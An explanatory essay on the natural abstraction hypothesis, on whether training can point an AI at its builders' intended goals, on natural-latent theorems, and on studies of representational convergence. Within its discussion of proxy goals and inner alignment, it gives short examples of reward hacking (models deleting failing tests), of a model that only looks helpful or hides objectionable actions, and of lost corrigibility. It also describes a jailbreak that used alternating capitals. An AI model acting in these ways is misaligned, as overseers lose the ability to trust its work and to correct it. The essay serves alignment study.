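# The natural abstraction hypothesis and whether training can give an AI the goals its builders intend

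## Two separate questions about an AI's goals

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that a limited set of high-level concepts (tree, wheel, temperature) summarises the physical world well, that humans use these concepts, and that many other learners, including artificial ones, converge on them. It matters to researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what their builders want. If the hypothesis holds, an advanced AI will probably have concepts close to ours, and builders who want it to look after people, or just to follow instructions, can try to train it to pursue a concept it already has. Some researchers accept this but doubt that the usual way of training AI can make a system pursue any chosen concept. People tend to argue about both questions at once, but an exchange on the forum LessWrong in June 2024 separated them.

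### The exchange of June 2024

The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed and named the natural abstraction hypothesis. He discussed his plan for understanding agency through natural abstractions in *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), the fifteenth episode of AXRP, a podcast of interviews about AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is the best-known proponent of the view that superhuman AI, built with anything like present methods, would very probably kill everyone. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists 43 reasons for thinking so. He was not particularly happy with the piece and introduced it as a "poorly organized list of individual rants".

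In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth looked for a "delta", one small difference that would turn his own picture of AI into Yudkowsky's. Two computer programs that are identical except for one parameter, set to 5 in one and 0.3 in the other, may give very different results in many places, and two people's beliefs can differ in the same way. Wentworth's best guess was that Yudkowsky basically rejects natural abstraction. He pointed to item 33 of the list, where Yudkowsky wrote that an AI does not build its thoughts from human concepts and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

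Wentworth then worked out what follows if Yudkowsky is right. An *ontology* here means the set of concepts in which a mind represents the world. A commenter under Wentworth's post gave a standard example of two ontologies that fail to match: humans think in terms of rigid bodies and fluids, while an AI thinks in terms of atoms and the void. If human concepts have no faithful translation into the AI's ontology at all, nobody can give the AI human values. Nor can anyone get it to follow instructions reliably, because the meanings of the words have no counterpart inside it. An AI that did have the goal of keeping humans around would apply its own category of "human", and might replace us with something that fits the category but takes fewer resources. Anyone who looked inside the system would find little more than weak correlations.

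Corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let its overseers correct, modify or shut it down, is probably lost too. It matters because it is a more modest target than the whole of human values, and a corrigible AI with somewhat wrong goals leaves people a chance to fix them. Wentworth noted that Yudkowsky keeps some hope for corrigibility, since it might be a natural enough concept to translate even into a very alien ontology.

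Wentworth wrote that a 99% probability of doom looks reasonable in a world like that. If natural abstraction basically works, all of those options become available again. He put the chance that Yudkowsky is right on this one point at about 10 to 20%.

Yudkowsky answered the next day. He expected some overlap between an AI's concepts and ours, more for electrons than for human values. He also doubted that machine learning can "robustly point the AI in any builder-intended direction whatsoever", even if a reasonably short translation from the intended direction into the AI's ontology exists at the time of training. He called this an entirely separate concern and guessed that more of the disagreement lay there.

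Wentworth replied that it did not, and that he shares the doubt. He does not expect machine-learning-style training to point an AI robustly where its builders want, and he places most of his hope in other methods, such as editing a trained model. He added that this doubt separates him from more optimistic people such as Quintin Pope, whose *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* presents alignment as far less difficult than Yudkowsky claims.

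The first question is whether the AI has the concept its builders care about. The second is whether training can make that concept the AI's goal, rather than something it merely understands. Making a chosen concept an AI's goal is called *targeting*. Wentworth answers "probably yes" to the first question and "not reliably" to the second, which is consistent only if the two questions are distinct.

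Two chess players show that sharing concepts is separate from sharing goals. Both see the board in terms of material, king safety and control of the centre, and they may agree exactly on who stands better and why, but they want opposite results. A conventional chess program even uses a single evaluation of the position for both sides, picking moves that raise the number when it plays White and moves that lower it when it plays Black. The same chess knowledge therefore serves opposite goals. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a separate document from Yudkowsky's list despite the shared title, states the general principle: "In principle, intelligence can be directed toward any compact goal". Shared concepts can even make matters worse, because an AI that understands precisely which actions people object to is as well placed to hide those actions as to avoid them.

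### What it takes to have a concept

The question of concepts is harder to pin down than it looks. One reader of Wentworth's post did not see why ontology mattered. The reader argued that a powerful AI can surely understand how humans think, since language models already do to some extent, so the only issue is whether it wants what we want.

Wentworth answered with a toy example of an AI that can predict people without doing any of its own thinking in human concepts. The AI models the entire world directly as quantum fields. Its simulation includes humans, so it can work out what any human would say or do. It could even do well on an exam in English by simulating the grader as a physical system and choosing the marks on paper that lead to a high score, without ever needing to understand the question as a human would. Wentworth added that nobody expects an AI of this kind and that his own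 median view was closer to the reader's.

This matters for goals because an AI holds its goal in its own ontology. If someone tells the quantum-field AI to improve a company in a way the owners would accept, what it optimises depends on its own notions of "company" and "accept", which may match ours in familiar cases and diverge badly in new ones. The reader thought that the AI could close the gap by predicting, case by case, what a human would count as "the company". Another, more pessimistic commenter on the same post drew a similar distinction. He rejected natural abstraction because he thought any world-model with much smaller prediction errors than ours would have to use very different concepts. He still expected powerful AIs to understand humans just fine, by representing our flawed model of the world alongside their own better one.

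The example establishes the order of the two questions, though a sceptical reader might fairly object to relying on it heavily, since everyone in the thread agreed it was computationally absurd. The AI's ontology must contain something that corresponds to the intended goal before training can target it. Even then, targeting it is an open problem, and understanding why requires knowing what training does.

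### How developers make a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers that start out random and are adjusted during training.

The first stage is pretraining. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text and score its prediction at each position. The score is the *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

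L = −log p(actual next token | preceding text)

A probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69, a probability of 0.9 costs about 0.11, and certainty in the right token costs nothing. *Gradient descent* is the procedure that brings the loss down. For each parameter, the computer calculates how much the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. It then moves all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

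θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

Here θ is the set of parameters, ∇L (the gradient) is the list of sensitivities just described, and η is the step size. Training repeats this update a huge number of times, on one batch of text after another.

A model learns its concepts because they help lower the loss, not because anyone writes them in, and they can apply well beyond the training text. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave an example in an interview that a commenter quotes under lc's *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*. He recalled that an early model, given a list of house prices and floor areas, would continue the pattern, in effect doing a crude linear regression on numbers that weren't in its training data.

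A pretrained model will continue more or less any text, including vile text, in the style of its sources. Fine-tuning turns it into an assistant. Developers may write example conversations and train the model on them with the same loss as in pretraining. They may have people compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, and then make the language model more likely to give answers with high predicted ratings. Or they may reward it automatically, for instance when a program it has written passes a set of tests. Training on ratings or rewards is called *reinforcement learning*. Amodei said Anthropic takes the same approach to reinforcement learning as to pretraining, training on a wide range of tasks and aiming for skills that generalise, rather than trying to cover every skill one by one.

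Examples, ratings and rewards have one thing in common, which is that the score depends on the model's outputs. No term in the formula refers to a goal. Gradient descent certainly changes what goes on inside the model, and if the model has goals it changes those, but only by way of their effect on outputs. Take two settings of the parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, that produce identical outputs on every training example. Then

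L(θ₁) = L(θ₂)

and this is so even if a model with θ₁ is trying to help its users while a model with θ₂ is trying to look helpful. Which of the two a training run arrives at depends on other things, such as the architecture, the starting parameters and the order of the data. The equation does not show that the bad outcome is likely. It shows that a good score leaves the matter undecided.

### Where targeting can fail

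One of the commenters under Wentworth's post applied this to an AI with a human overseer. Because developers cannot find the overseer in the model's internal representation and tell the model to defer to that person, they can only reward outputs that match the overseer's and hope that, over enough varied situations, the best way to match the overseer is to model the overseer. Errors show up while a real person gives feedback, but when the person is absent, the model's behaviour depends on whatever stand-in it learned, which may not resemble the person. The commenter was assuming that natural abstraction fails, which makes a poor stand-in much more likely. He also faced the reasonable objection that someone could always be present, and that a model trained on human writing has had a lot of practice at working out what particular humans think.

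A *proxy* is a stand-in that agrees with the intended goal on the training data but can differ from it elsewhere. The intended goal is what the builders want the AI to pursue, as opposed to what their data or reward measures. Astral Codex Ten's *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* gives a hypothetical example. A model punished for lying about whether it finished a Python program in the time allowed might learn not to lie about that, without learning a general rule against lying. The same post also gives a real example. For a while, ChatGPT refused to explain how to make methamphetamine when users asked in ordinary type, but explained it when they asked in alternating capitals. Training had taught it to refuse a narrower set of requests than the developers intended. This is evidence about a refusal habit in an early product, and is only suggestive about what a more capable system would come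 to pursue.

Alignment researchers classify such failures by where the mismatch arises. *Outer alignment* is the match between the training objective and what the builders want. It fails if, for example, the builders want a working program but the objective rewards passing the tests, because a model may then score well by deleting the failing tests. *Inner alignment* is the match between the training objective and the goal the trained model pursues. It can fail even when the objective is flawless. A model penalized for every lie may still learn some other goal that happened to produce honest answers throughout training.

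Outer and inner failures are hard to separate in practice, because training applies an objective only to particular examples. The Python case could be called an outer failure, because the examples covered too little, or an inner one, because the model learned the wrong lesson from them. Yudkowsky's doubt about pointing an AI in an intended direction covers both, as does the word "targeting". An AI can fail in either way even if it has the right concept, so the model that deletes tests may still have an accurate concept of a working program.

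The same doubt came up two years later in the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, where one participant claimed that nobody knows whether current models' preferences concern the world or merely their own inputs, and that developers have no reliable way to control which preferences a model acquires. His opponent found both claims reasonable but disputed Yudkowsky's narrower thesis that there is a special theoretical obstacle to making a system care about things in the world. He also pointed out that models now delete tests less often, so developers clearly have some influence. Shaping a model's goals "robustly", as Yudkowsky puts it, requires much more than some influence, and the argument is largely about how much more.

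The two questions can still bear on each other. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, grants in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI can know what "helpfulness" or "honesty" means without caring about either. But current models need to grasp such concepts very early, and he thinks this makes it more likely that the concepts will structure their motivations. He contrasts this with natural selection, which Yudkowsky often compares to AI training. Natural selection could not have pointed human motives at inclusive genetic fitness, because biologists only formulated that concept in the 1960s. The strength of Carlsmith's argument depends on whether the concepts inside trained models really are the human ones.

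## What the natural abstraction hypothesis claims and what has been proved

Wentworth splits the natural abstraction hypothesis into three sub-claims.

*Abstractability* is the claim that, for most physical systems, the information that is relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than a full description of the system. *Human-compatibility* is the claim that people use these summaries in everyday thought and language. *Convergence* is the claim that a wide variety of other learners arrive at roughly the same summaries. Abstractability could be true without human-compatibility if human brains, because of their history, summarised the world in an eccentric way. Even if both were true, convergence could still be false, because neural networks could find different summaries that work just as well.

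Abstractability is the least disputed part of the hypothesis. An engineer could in principle predict what a computer will do by tracking every electron in the chip. Tracking the voltages at certain points gives almost the same predictions with far fewer variables, and treating the chip as an ideal logic circuit usually works about as well.

For the other two sub-claims, Wentworth and Lorell point to how quickly small children learn words (*Natural Latents*, 2025). A handful of examples can't single out one meaning from everything a word might mean, so the child must already have a short list of candidates, much the same as the adult's. That is decent evidence of convergence among humans, who share a brain design. Wentworth and Lorell also cite signs of convergence among neural networks, which need separate treatment.

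### Information that is relevant far away

A full description of an oak in a field would give the position of every molecule in every leaf, but almost none of that detail has a predictable effect on anything a hundred metres away. The effect of one leaf's flutter gets lost among countless other small disturbances. The tree's position, its height and whether it is in leaf still matter at that distance. A bird looking for a nest site and a surveyor drawing a map want different things, but the same few facts about the oak affect both of them. This is the basic reason for expecting different minds to have overlapping concepts.

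The relevance of information about an object depends on its surroundings as well as on the object itself. If a single tree were all that remained of the Earth, most of its genetic sequence would not help predict anything far away. In a world with many related trees, the sequence of one predicts a great deal about the others, so a typical oak genome is a good candidate for a natural concept. That genome is far too large for a human brain to hold, so a natural summary need not be small enough for people to use.

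Nate Soares of MIRI used a cleaner example, a gas, to explain why the hypothesis appeals to him, in a 2023 review that was otherwise quite critical of Wentworth's results. In his example, someone tries to predict the velocity of one particle in a sealed box after a very long time. A person with nearly perfect knowledge of the starting positions, and enough computing power to simulate every collision, could work it out. Everyone else ends up with the same probability distribution, which depends only on the average energy per particle, because the collisions have made every other fact about the starting state useless to them. Even a superintelligence in that position would have to use the same concept as a physics student. Soares described it as a "wild hope" that concepts like "tree" and "window" resemble energy in this respect.

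Wentworth's early attempt to make this precise was the *telephone theorem*, named after the game in which children whisper a message down a line. Let X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → … be a chain in which each variable depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. The mutual information I(X₀; Xₜ) is the number of bits that Xₜ carries about X₀. It can never rise along the chain or fall below zero, so it must level off. The only information that survives in the long run is therefore information that later links pass on with almost no loss, such as the energy of an isolated gas.

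### Stronger and weaker versions

People often use the same name for a weaker claim, that the world supports a modest number of useful sets of concepts and different minds may settle on different ones. Navigators from different cultures, for instance, have reached their destinations using quite different concepts. A defender of the stronger hypothesis can answer that the environment gave them all the same limited set of options, and their tools and aims decided which they chose. If the stronger version is true, people building an AI should expect it to have roughly their concepts, whereas on the weaker version they can only hope to find those concepts if they search widely.

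Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who published a long review of Wentworth's theory in 2023, spelled out what convergence requires. Learners must draw their concepts from the same small pool of information. The pool must also consist of fairly separate concepts. A rotating gear has a rotational velocity ω and a temperature T, but someone could equally well track the single quantity

ω^α · T^β

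for any numbers α and β. If minds really used such mixtures, they could slide smoothly from one concept to the next and would have little reason to stop at the same place. Finally, a general learner must be able to pick up any concept in the pool once it becomes relevant. A person who has never seen snow has no concept of it but will form one after a few minutes in a snowstorm.

*Abstractions are not Natural* quotes the phrase "a wide variety of cognitive systems" in its opening summary of the hypothesis. This phrase makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because whenever two systems turn out not to share a concept, a defender can reply that the claim was only ever about most systems. Critics have reasonably asked what would count as strong evidence against it. According to Chan, Lang and Jenner, Wentworth's working answer was that he meant distributed systems produced by local selection pressures.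 That includes brains and neural networks, but the boundary isn't sharp.

None of these versions implies that minds converge on values. Minds might not even share the concept of "human values", since the hypothesis could be true of concepts like trees and temperature but not of that one.

### Natural latents

Two theories can agree on every prediction and still have entirely different parts, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. So two minds might predict the world equally well without sharing any concepts. Wentworth and Lorell looked for conditions that rule this out.

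They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who both observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two regions of a gas or two batches of coin flips. Each agent explains the observations with a *latent variable*, or latent, which is something nobody observes directly. Temperature and the bias of a coin are both latents. The symbol Λ (the Greek capital lambda) stands for a latent.

A latent *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent given its value:

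P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ then give no further information about each other. For example, the bias of a die mediates between its rolls, because someone who already knows the bias learns nothing about the next roll from the last one.

A latent is *redundant* if an observer can read it off from each part alone, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) and also Λ = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. The colour of a bicycle in a photograph is roughly like this, since any small patch of the frame reveals it. Real cases are rarely exact, so the working definition uses entropy. H(Λ | Xᵢ) is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains for someone who has seen Xᵢ. A fair coin that nobody has looked at has 1 bit of entropy and a known fact has none. A latent is approximately redundant if

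H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for each i

for some small error ε. Mediation has an approximate form too, in which the information that X₁ and X₂ still share, given Λ, must not exceed some small number of bits.

A *natural latent* is a latent variable that meets both conditions. Temperature is the standard example. If two chunks of a gas at equilibrium are far apart and each contains a great many particles, an observer can estimate the temperature precisely from either one, so temperature is redundant. Once the observer knows the temperature, the positions and velocities in one chunk provide practically no information about those in the other, because chaotic motion has erased every other connection. Temperature therefore also mediates.

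Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. Suppose two cards each show a number from 1 to 4. A coin flip decides whether both numbers are low (1 or 2) or both high (3 or 4), and each number is then chosen independently at random from that range. Whether the pair is low or high can be read from either card, and the cards are independent once it is known, so "low or high" is an exact natural latent. If instead the second card copies the first 90% of the time and is random otherwise, every combination is possible. Only trivial facts can then be read with certainty from either card alone, yet the cards are not independent. Using the first card as the latent gives perfect mediation but leaves a redundancy error of about half a bit.

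### The two theorems

Wentworth and Lorell's basic result is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. If a latent M mediates between X₁ and X₂, and R is redundant over them, then R is a function of M. Intuitively, R can be determined from either X₁ or X₂ alone, and M accounts for everything the two share, so M must already contain R.

The exact case has a short proof. Hold M fixed. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both of these equal R, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it never varies. For each value of M, therefore, R has just one value. In the approximate case, with errors ε_med for mediation and ε_red for redundancy, the bound is

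H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

A natural latent is both a mediator and redundant. It is the smallest mediator, since every other mediator contains it, and the largest redundant variable, since it contains every other redundant variable. Two natural latents over the same pair of observables therefore determine each other, which makes them the same concept under different labels.

The translation theorem builds on this. Suppose Alice has a latent A that mediates between X₁ and X₂. All she knows about Bob is that he makes the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ and that his latent B also mediates between them. A is guaranteed to be a function of B if and only if A is a natural latent.

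The "if" half is the basic result over again, with B as the mediator and A as the redundant variable. For the "only if" half, notice that Bob is free to use X₁ itself as his latent. It counts as a mediator, because once X₁ is fixed there is nothing left in it that could vary together with X₂. Alice's guarantee has to cover this Bob, so A must be a function of X₁. Bob could just as well have used X₂, so A must be a function of X₂ as well. But a variable that is a function of each part alone is redundant, and A was a mediator to begin with, so A is natural. (The theorem does need that assumption about A. A constant is a function of anything Bob might use, and it is useless as a concept.)

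The guarantee holds even if Bob has formed no concept at all. If he uses X₁ as his latent, he has merely stored half of the data, yet Alice's concept is still a function of what he stored. Much the same is true of the imaginary AI that models everything as quantum fields. If temperature is a natural latent over two regions, and the field state that the AI tracks explains all the interaction between them, then temperature is a function of that field state, whether or not anything inside the AI corresponds to the word. So the theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that Bob thinks in Alice's terms.

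Convergence requires further argument, which Wentworth and Lorell offer only informally. A system with limited bandwidth that has to predict one part of the world from another should tend towards the smallest variable that is enough for the prediction, which is the natural latent when one exists. A system that must keep working when individual inputs fail should tend to track whatever is redundant across them. Both arguments are plausible, but they depend on the kinds of pressure that training puts on a system, which the theorems do not cover.

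### A worked example with coins

Carol has a coin of unknown bias, and she considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is whichever side came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. X₁ and X₂ are the two batches of flips. The bias mediates between them exactly. The median is approximately redundant, because it will nearly always be the same in both batches.

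The redundancy error comes from the cases in which the two batches might have different medians. Wentworth and Lorell calculated the average uncertainty about the first batch's median for someone who has seen only the second batch, and got 0.058 bits. A rough estimate gives about the same figure. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so the median is in doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. The prior probability of that is about 0.06, and the uncertainty in that range is up to 1 bit. Multiplying the two gives 0.06 bits.

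The basic theorem then limits how uncertain the median can be for someone who knows the bias:

H(median | bias) ≤ 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

The median has 1 bit of entropy to begin with, so the bias determines most of it, and a person who guessed the median from the bias would be wrong at most about 6% of the time. The factor of 2 is larger than necessary here. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero and the bound drops to 0.058.

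A variable can be redundant without being a natural latent. The median is an example, because it reveals only whether the bias is above or below one half, and the two batches share much more information than that. Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias itself to be an approximate natural latent in a similar case, 1,000 rolls of a die. Their error bound is poor if they treat each roll as a separate observable, but it improves if they compare the first 500 rolls with the last 500. Even then, no finite batch determines every digit of the bias. Rounding the bias coarsely makes it easier to read from one batch but worsens mediation, because the two batches remain correlated through the discarded digits.

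### What the theorems assume and leave open

The theorem applies only if Alice and Bob divide the world into X₁ and X₂ in the same way and assign the same probabilities to them. Those probabilities need not be correct, and Alice and Bob may disagree about everything else. Each agent's latents must also explain all of the interaction between the two parts.

Even when these conditions hold, the theorems do not show which human concepts are natural latents. "Temperature" almost certainly is one in the right setting. Whether "three" is one is much less clear, as one reader of the Chan, Lang and Jenner review pointed out. The rug, the sweater and the water bottle on a bedroom floor are three objects, but nobody could learn that by examining the rug. A defender could instead look for "three" across many sets of three things, though that seems to require someone to have picked out the sets already.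 People also care about many things that ordinary sensors come nowhere near determining, so the redundancy condition fails for them.

Nor do the theorems establish that real neural networks use natural latents where they exist. That is something to measure.

### The 2023 criticisms

When Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote their review, the central results were the telephone theorem and some related sketches. They doubted Wentworth's claim that the core theory was about 80% complete. Soares published his own review soon afterwards, based on a long correspondence with Wentworth and a shared journey of about 36 hours.

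Both reviews objected that the results held only in an infinite limit. The telephone theorem describes what information survives after infinitely many links, but everyday concepts work at intermediate distances. For example, the speed of a gear matters to someone a few feet away but is undetectable in another galaxy. Soares had studied a related theorem about infinitely many variables and could not see how it applied to ordinary objects, complaining, "There are only finitely many windows!" Wentworth agreed that finite approximations were the right goal and admitted that they had turned out harder than he expected.

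Natural latents largely fix this. *Natural Latents: The Math*, the post that set out the new framework, described good handling of approximation as a major piece that had been missing. The 2025 theorems apply to just two observables, with a definite error in bits, as the coin example shows.

The claim that the summaries are small has not been proved. Wentworth had called it basically proven, but Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out that no theorem addressed it, and he conceded that he had been overexcited. He had hoped to use a generalised version of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, an old result in statistics. The theorem is roughly that if a small summary captures everything a large body of data reveals about some underlying parameters, then the data must follow a simple type of distribution. Soares objected that this assumes small summaries exist, which is what needs explaining. Wentworth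 accepted that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems". An attempt to connect the theorem to natural abstractions also failed, and Wentworth told the reviewers he thought it 80% likely that the statement he had wanted to prove was false. The definition of a natural latent sets no limit on size, so it doesn't show that the summaries are small either.

Another objection is that whether information is redundant depends on how one divides the world into variables. Chan, Lang and Jenner imagined two particles on a line that are always both on the positive side or both on the negative side. The position of either particle reveals the side, so the side is redundant information. But one could also describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles, and then the redundancy disappears. Soares had a related worry that defining "window" as whatever one can infer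 about a window from all the other windows looks circular, because someone has to pick out the windows first.

Wentworth answered that physics supplies a preferred division. Causes act locally, so it makes sense to divide the world into patches of space and time rather than use variables that each mix five distant patches. How anyone describes the inside of a patch makes no difference to the theory. One reviewer remained tentatively sceptical, because the centre of mass is a legitimate quantity and combines particles that may be far apart. The 2025 paper doesn't resolve the dispute, because it assumes that the agents can agree on a division.

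The reviewers also pointed out that information theory doesn't measure how hard information is to extract. Cryptographers use scrambling functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to undo. In the information-theoretic sense, a scrambled message still contains the entire original, but it is useless to anyone trying to read it. Similarly, two minds could hold the same information, yet one mind's version could be practically impossible to recover from the other's. Wentworth agreed completely and said that representation had become his main work. The criticism still applies to the translation theorem, which guarantees that Alice's concept is a function of Bob's latent but doesn't limit how long that function takes to compute. This may be the most serious gap for anyone who wants to find a concept inside an AI and use it.

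Soares guessed that a definition loose enough to include windows will also include a huge number of other natural abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and objectives will decide which of them it pays attention to. The uniqueness result only partly addresses this. A given pair of observables has at most one natural latent, up to relabelling and small errors, but the world contains an enormous number of pairs, and the mathematics doesn't determine which ones two different minds will both attend to.

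### Later trouble and repairs

The guarantee also depends on Alice and Bob making exactly the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell's own *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows how much, using the example of a channel that carries a million bits, with X₁ as input and X₂ as output. If the channel works, X₂ is a perfect copy of X₁. If it is broken, X₂ is random. Alice is almost certain that it works and gives a probability of 1/2⁵⁰ to its being broken. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and gives a probability of 1/2⁵⁰ to its working.

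They measured the distance between the two sets of predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average number of bits of evidence that would favour one set over the other if it were true:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

It comes to about 50 bits in either direction, which is tiny compared with a million. Yet Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, while Bob's is empty because he believes the two ends of the channel have nothing in common. Both latents are natural to within about a billionth of a bit, and Alice's shows that a natural latent need not be small. Varying the numbers can make the latents as close to exact as desired while the gap between them grows enormous.

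Several readers doubted that this was a defect. One said that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can make neuroscientists rethink how a whole system works, so a little evidence should be able to overturn a set of concepts. The reader also suspected that a realistic agent would keep "working" and "broken" as two separate hypotheses, each with its own concepts, instead of finding a single latent for the mixture.

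The authors considered measuring closeness in some other way, or building the theory around one true distribution that both agents try to learn. They made most progress by choosing the latent more carefully. An agent can always construct a latent by *resampling*, drawing a fresh value for each observable from its probabilities given the others. In the channel example, Alice's and Bob's resampled latents still differ by about a million bits in how much they convey, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what any particular value of the latent implies about the channel. In an addition to *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* that July, they proved a general bound of this kind, which grows with the number of variables and which they called mediocre. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* shows that a latent that is approximately natural over a mixture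 of distributions, and stays so as the weights of the mixture change, is also approximately natural over each distribution separately.

Another repair concerns the definition of redundancy, which was looser in Wentworth and Lorell's earlier work. It required only that each part alone reveal as much about the latent as both parts together, so a latent could contain irrelevant random noise and still qualify. They call latents that meet this looser definition *stochastic*. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* introduced the stricter kind, which they call *deterministic*. Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, but deterministic ones give much cleaner guarantees. If every stochastic natural latent came with a deterministic one of similar quality, the theory could have both advantages.

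In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof. That August they announced their own in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists", but one step was invalid. The translation theorem still held, because it is about deterministic latents, but they could no longer be sure that it also covered the stochastic cases. They published a new proof in *Redux* in August 2026. A reader's comment there gives a reason why the result can't be strengthened very far. A stochastic latent can switch at random between two summaries, which a deterministic one can't do, so a stronger version requiring the deterministic latent to mediate at least as well as the stochastic one fails. The new proof is only two months old, and because the earlier one had an error, some caution seems sensible.

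The requirement of identical predictions is still the weak point for AI. The people who most want a guarantee of translation worry about systems that predict the world much better than we do, and those systems' predictions about the observables will differ from ours. A theorem that held despite small disagreements would at least cover the parts of the world where an AI's predictions are only slightly better than ours. In the discussion of the 2025 paper, the authors confirmed that they do not have one in general, but pointed to a variant built on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity, as a partial way around the problem. One reader was unconvinced because both agents still observe the same data in that variant.

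## Whether trained networks converge on shared, human-like concepts

Researchers can measure whether neural networks agree with each other and whether they agree with people, and the two results can differ. If networks all shared a concept that no human has, their builders would gain little from that convergence. Most of the work so far compares networks with each other, which takes only a computer and some downloaded models.

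### Comparing two networks

When a network processes a photograph or a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands long. This list is the network's *representation* of the input, also called an embedding, and can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Comparing two networks' raw numbers is pointless because each network develops its own axes during training, so it is more useful to compare the distances between points. If both networks place a photo of a spaniel close to photos of other dogs and far from photos of lorries, they have organised those photos in a similar way.

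The *mutual nearest-neighbour score* builds on this. Both networks, A and B, process the same n items. For each item i, N_A(i) is the set of the k items closest to it in A, and N_B(i) is the same for B. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

score = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

The score is 1 when the neighbours are identical and about k/n when the networks are unrelated. If every image has a caption, the method can also compare a vision model given the images with a language model given the captions.

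### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that networks with different training objectives and different kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, with images and text as the shadows that the prisoners see instead of real things. The idea is close to the convergence part of the natural abstraction hypothesis, though it concerns whole representations rather than individual concepts.

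"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. Models that did well on a wide range of visual tasks represented the photographs similarly, while weak models varied more. The paper then compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, measuring how many of each item's 10 nearest neighbours were the same in both models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models.

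However, the highest scores were only about 0.16, which means the two kinds of model shared between one and two neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about a tenth of a neighbour, so the effect is real, but the representations are far from the same. Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest of the gap is noise or a major difference still to be explained.

They also gave a mathematical reason to expect convergence. Suppose a network learns to tell which observations tend to occur close together in time. For the kind of training they analysed, the best solution makes the similarity of two observations a and b equal, up to a constant, to

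K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

which is positive if a and b occur together more often than chance would predict. Now suppose every event in the world produces exactly one image and one sentence, and neither loses any information. The probabilities are then the same for the images as for the sentences, so both networks end up with the same similarities.

Real captions leave out much of what an image shows. A sentence can't convey what a total solar eclipse looks like, and a belief in freedom of speech is hard to show in a photograph. The scores rose with more detailed captions, which suggests that missing information explains part of the gap. Huh and colleagues also cautioned that narrow systems may find shortcuts that suit one task, and that AI researchers tend to favour designs that resemble human thinking, which could produce convergence for social reasons.

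### Correcting for chance and model size

Larger models can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. Some similarity measures rise by chance when representations have many dimensions and the sample is small. Researchers also commonly compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more layers to compare, so a high score by chance is more likely.

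Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for both effects by shuffling. They paired images with the wrong captions, recomputed the best match, and repeated this many times to find the score τ that unrelated data would rarely exceed. The corrected score is

s_corrected = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4, for instance, shrinks to about 0.17.

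Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. A measure that compares the full tables of pairwise similarities had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. For nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on distances or the overall layout. A correlation of 0.45 still indicates some relationship, though the language models came from only three families, so the 204 pairs are far from independent.

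*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this conclusion mixed up two differences between the measures. The neighbour measure was local and ignored distances, while the others were global and depended on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, it finds the n − 1 links that join all n items with the smallest total length, then scores two models by the fraction of links they share. Agreement on this measure survived the correction and generally rose with model capacity, so it does extend beyond small neighbourhoods.

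It weakened once they also required the lengths of the shared links to match. But these stricter tests are so strict that, at the middle setting, a 10% difference in one length reduces that link's contribution almost to zero. The natural abstraction hypothesis requires minds to group things in roughly the same way, not to agree on distances to within a few per cent.

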